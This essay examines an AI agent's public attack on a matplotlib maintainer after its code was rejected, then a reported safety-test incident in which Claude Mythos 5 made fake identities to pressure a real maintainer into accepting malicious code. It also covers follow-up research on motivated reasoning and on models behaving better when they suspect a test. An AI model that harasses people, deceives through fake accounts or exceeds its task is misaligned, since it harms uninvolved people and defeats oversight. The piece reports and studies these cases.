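The agent's apology acknowledged that the attack was wrong, but an apology normally also involves putting things right, and the agent's did not. The agent had published the post itself, so removing or correcting it would presumably have been easy. Keeping a record has some value, and Shambaugh asked the code-hosting site GitHub not to delete the agent's account for that reason. But anyone who found the attack on its own, such as an employer looking him up, would need a correction on the same page.

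It is also hard to know whether the apology led to better conduct. The agent made no further attacks, which is some evidence that the apology helped, but the operator had told the agent to be more professional, and that instruction might explain both the apology and the later restraint.

The operator also apologized to Shambaugh, who called the apology half-hearted. The operator could have done more than the agent to put things right, since they could post on the blog, as the agent could, and also switch the agent off. But as long as they stay anonymous, Shambaugh can't hold them to anything they promise.

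### A task meant for newcomers

The agent's post presented the dispute as a question of whether its code was good, but Shambaugh had posted the task to help new programmers learn how to contribute. He had found the possible improvement himself, and he spent longer measuring and describing it than he would have needed to make the change. The project sets such tasks aside for newcomers, who get help from experienced volunteers.

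The value of preparing a task for a beginner depends on who takes it. As a made-up example, suppose a volunteer could make a change in one hour but spends three hours preparing it for a beginner. If a beginner takes the task, stays and later gives the project 50 hours of work, the three hours were well spent. If an agent takes it and never becomes a regular contributor, the project has spent three hours to get one hour's work, though a count of contributions would look the same in both cases.

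This is why renewal is a better measure than output. Shambaugh calls AI agents "ephemeral", and that was true of MJ Rathbun, whose account became inactive soon after the operator came forward. An agent that kept good notes might contribute for years, but it would still have taken a task from someone who could have learned by doing it.

Matplotlib's rule also allowed more use of AI than the agent claimed. People could use AI to write a change if they understood it and could discuss it. The operator might have met that condition by reading the code and joining the conversation, although they would still have had to leave the beginners' tasks alone. But the operator told the agent, "You respond, dont ask me", which ruled this out because no one else could have taken responsibility for the work.

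The volunteers later decided that the change wasn't worth making anyway, because the speed gain was unreliable and varied between machines. One of Shambaugh's readers objected that a human beginner would have been annoyed to have finished work rejected for that reason. That is a fair point about the task, but a beginner could at least have learned from the discussion, including why a speedup on one computer may not be worth having.

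The direct harm to matplotlib seems to have been mostly lost volunteer time and damage to one volunteer's reputation. Nobody has published figures showing that newcomers or maintainers left because of the attack. But the next maintainer might accept a bad change to avoid a public insult, and that change would do more damage than any single blog post.

Other volunteer groups have noticed the attack. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* asks what would happen if AI agents started writing the magazine's articles or the profession's exams. It supposes that other volunteers would quickly identify and discipline the people behind the agents, but Shambaugh's experience suggests that identifying those people may be the difficult part.

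### An angry person, a character or a tool

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The comments under his own posts show more clearly what people thought the agent was.

Some readers compared the agent to a human, as people often do with an unfamiliar machine. One described it as a conscious mind that had reacted as anyone would and then taken responsibility by apologising. Thinking of the agent as an angry person does predict much of its behaviour, since a rejected person might well blame whoever rejected them, look for evidence of hypocrisy, and regret it afterwards. But a person sorry enough to apologise in public would probably also have taken down the insults, which the agent left up.

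Other readers saw a program playing a character. One said the attack followed the standard format of an online call-out, with Shambaugh's details filled in. This reading explains the attack's style and the quick change from outrage to remorse, since both are familiar from human writing. It also suggests that an operator could fix the problem by editing the character's instructions. But it doesn't show whether the agent would follow "Don't stand down" or the rule against being an asshole.

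Shambaugh accepts that such agents are computers playing characters but calls this irrelevant, since a burglar does the same harm whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. Shambaugh is right about the harm, but the distinction still matters for prevention, because rewriting the file that defines an agent's character is much easier than reforming a burglar.

Still other people saw the agent as a tool. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), one reader argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt, and that AI can't take responsibility for anything. People who thought this way were right to look for an operator and to expect that the operator could stop it. The account became inactive around the time that Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down. But if the operator is telling the truth, it would be wrong to assume that the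 operator wanted the attack, because a tool left running can do things its owner didn't expect.

### A test that reached a real maintainer

In July 2026, another AI system pressured a software maintainer, this time during a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether AI models could find protected data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

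Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". MJ Rathbun had attacked under its own name, over code that apparently nobody thought was malicious. Mythos 5 had no file with instructions to be combative, but it kept looking for ways to finish a hard task.

The test conditions made the behaviour easier. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. It hadn't specifically told them to leave real people alone, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. But the model also overstepped in runs with the correct instructions.

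It was much easier to find someone to answer for what Mythos 5 did. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It then told GitHub, contacted the people affected and published an account of its mistakes. It had records of every run, whereas Shambaugh had to work from the agent's public activity and the word of an anonymous stranger.

These two cases can't show how often agents attack people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used. The model also ran with safeguards off, and the general public can't use it that way. For OpenClaw, the rate can't be calculated, because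 nobody knows how many agents have had code rejected and done nothing about it. The cases also can't show whether an agent felt anger or remorse, because it could have written the same posts and messages without feeling either.

### Knowing that an attack is harmful and continuing it

Unlike Shambaugh, the institute could run the situation again. During a long task, a model writes summaries to keep track of its work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

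Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 such statements added. Yet with only about four added, it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A direct instruction therefore changed its behaviour far more than facts about the harm did. This bears on Véliz's claim that a machine responds to instructions and not to moral reasons. In this setting, Mythos 5 could state the moral reason, but the reason had little influence on what it did. People also do things they would condemn if asked, though most would surely hesitate after 16 reminders that the victim was real.

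The model might not have believed the reminders. It often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, but many of its reasons were poor. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was a character invented for the test, although many real programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

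Other models had a similar gap between words and conduct. Six of the seven the researchers compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would do harm. The gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, the gap is another reason to treat MJ Rathbun's apology as weak evidence of how the agent will behave next.

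Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and six of the eight models did so at least occasionally. Anthropic's later models hardly ever did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training explains the improvement. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which may partly explain their better behaviour.
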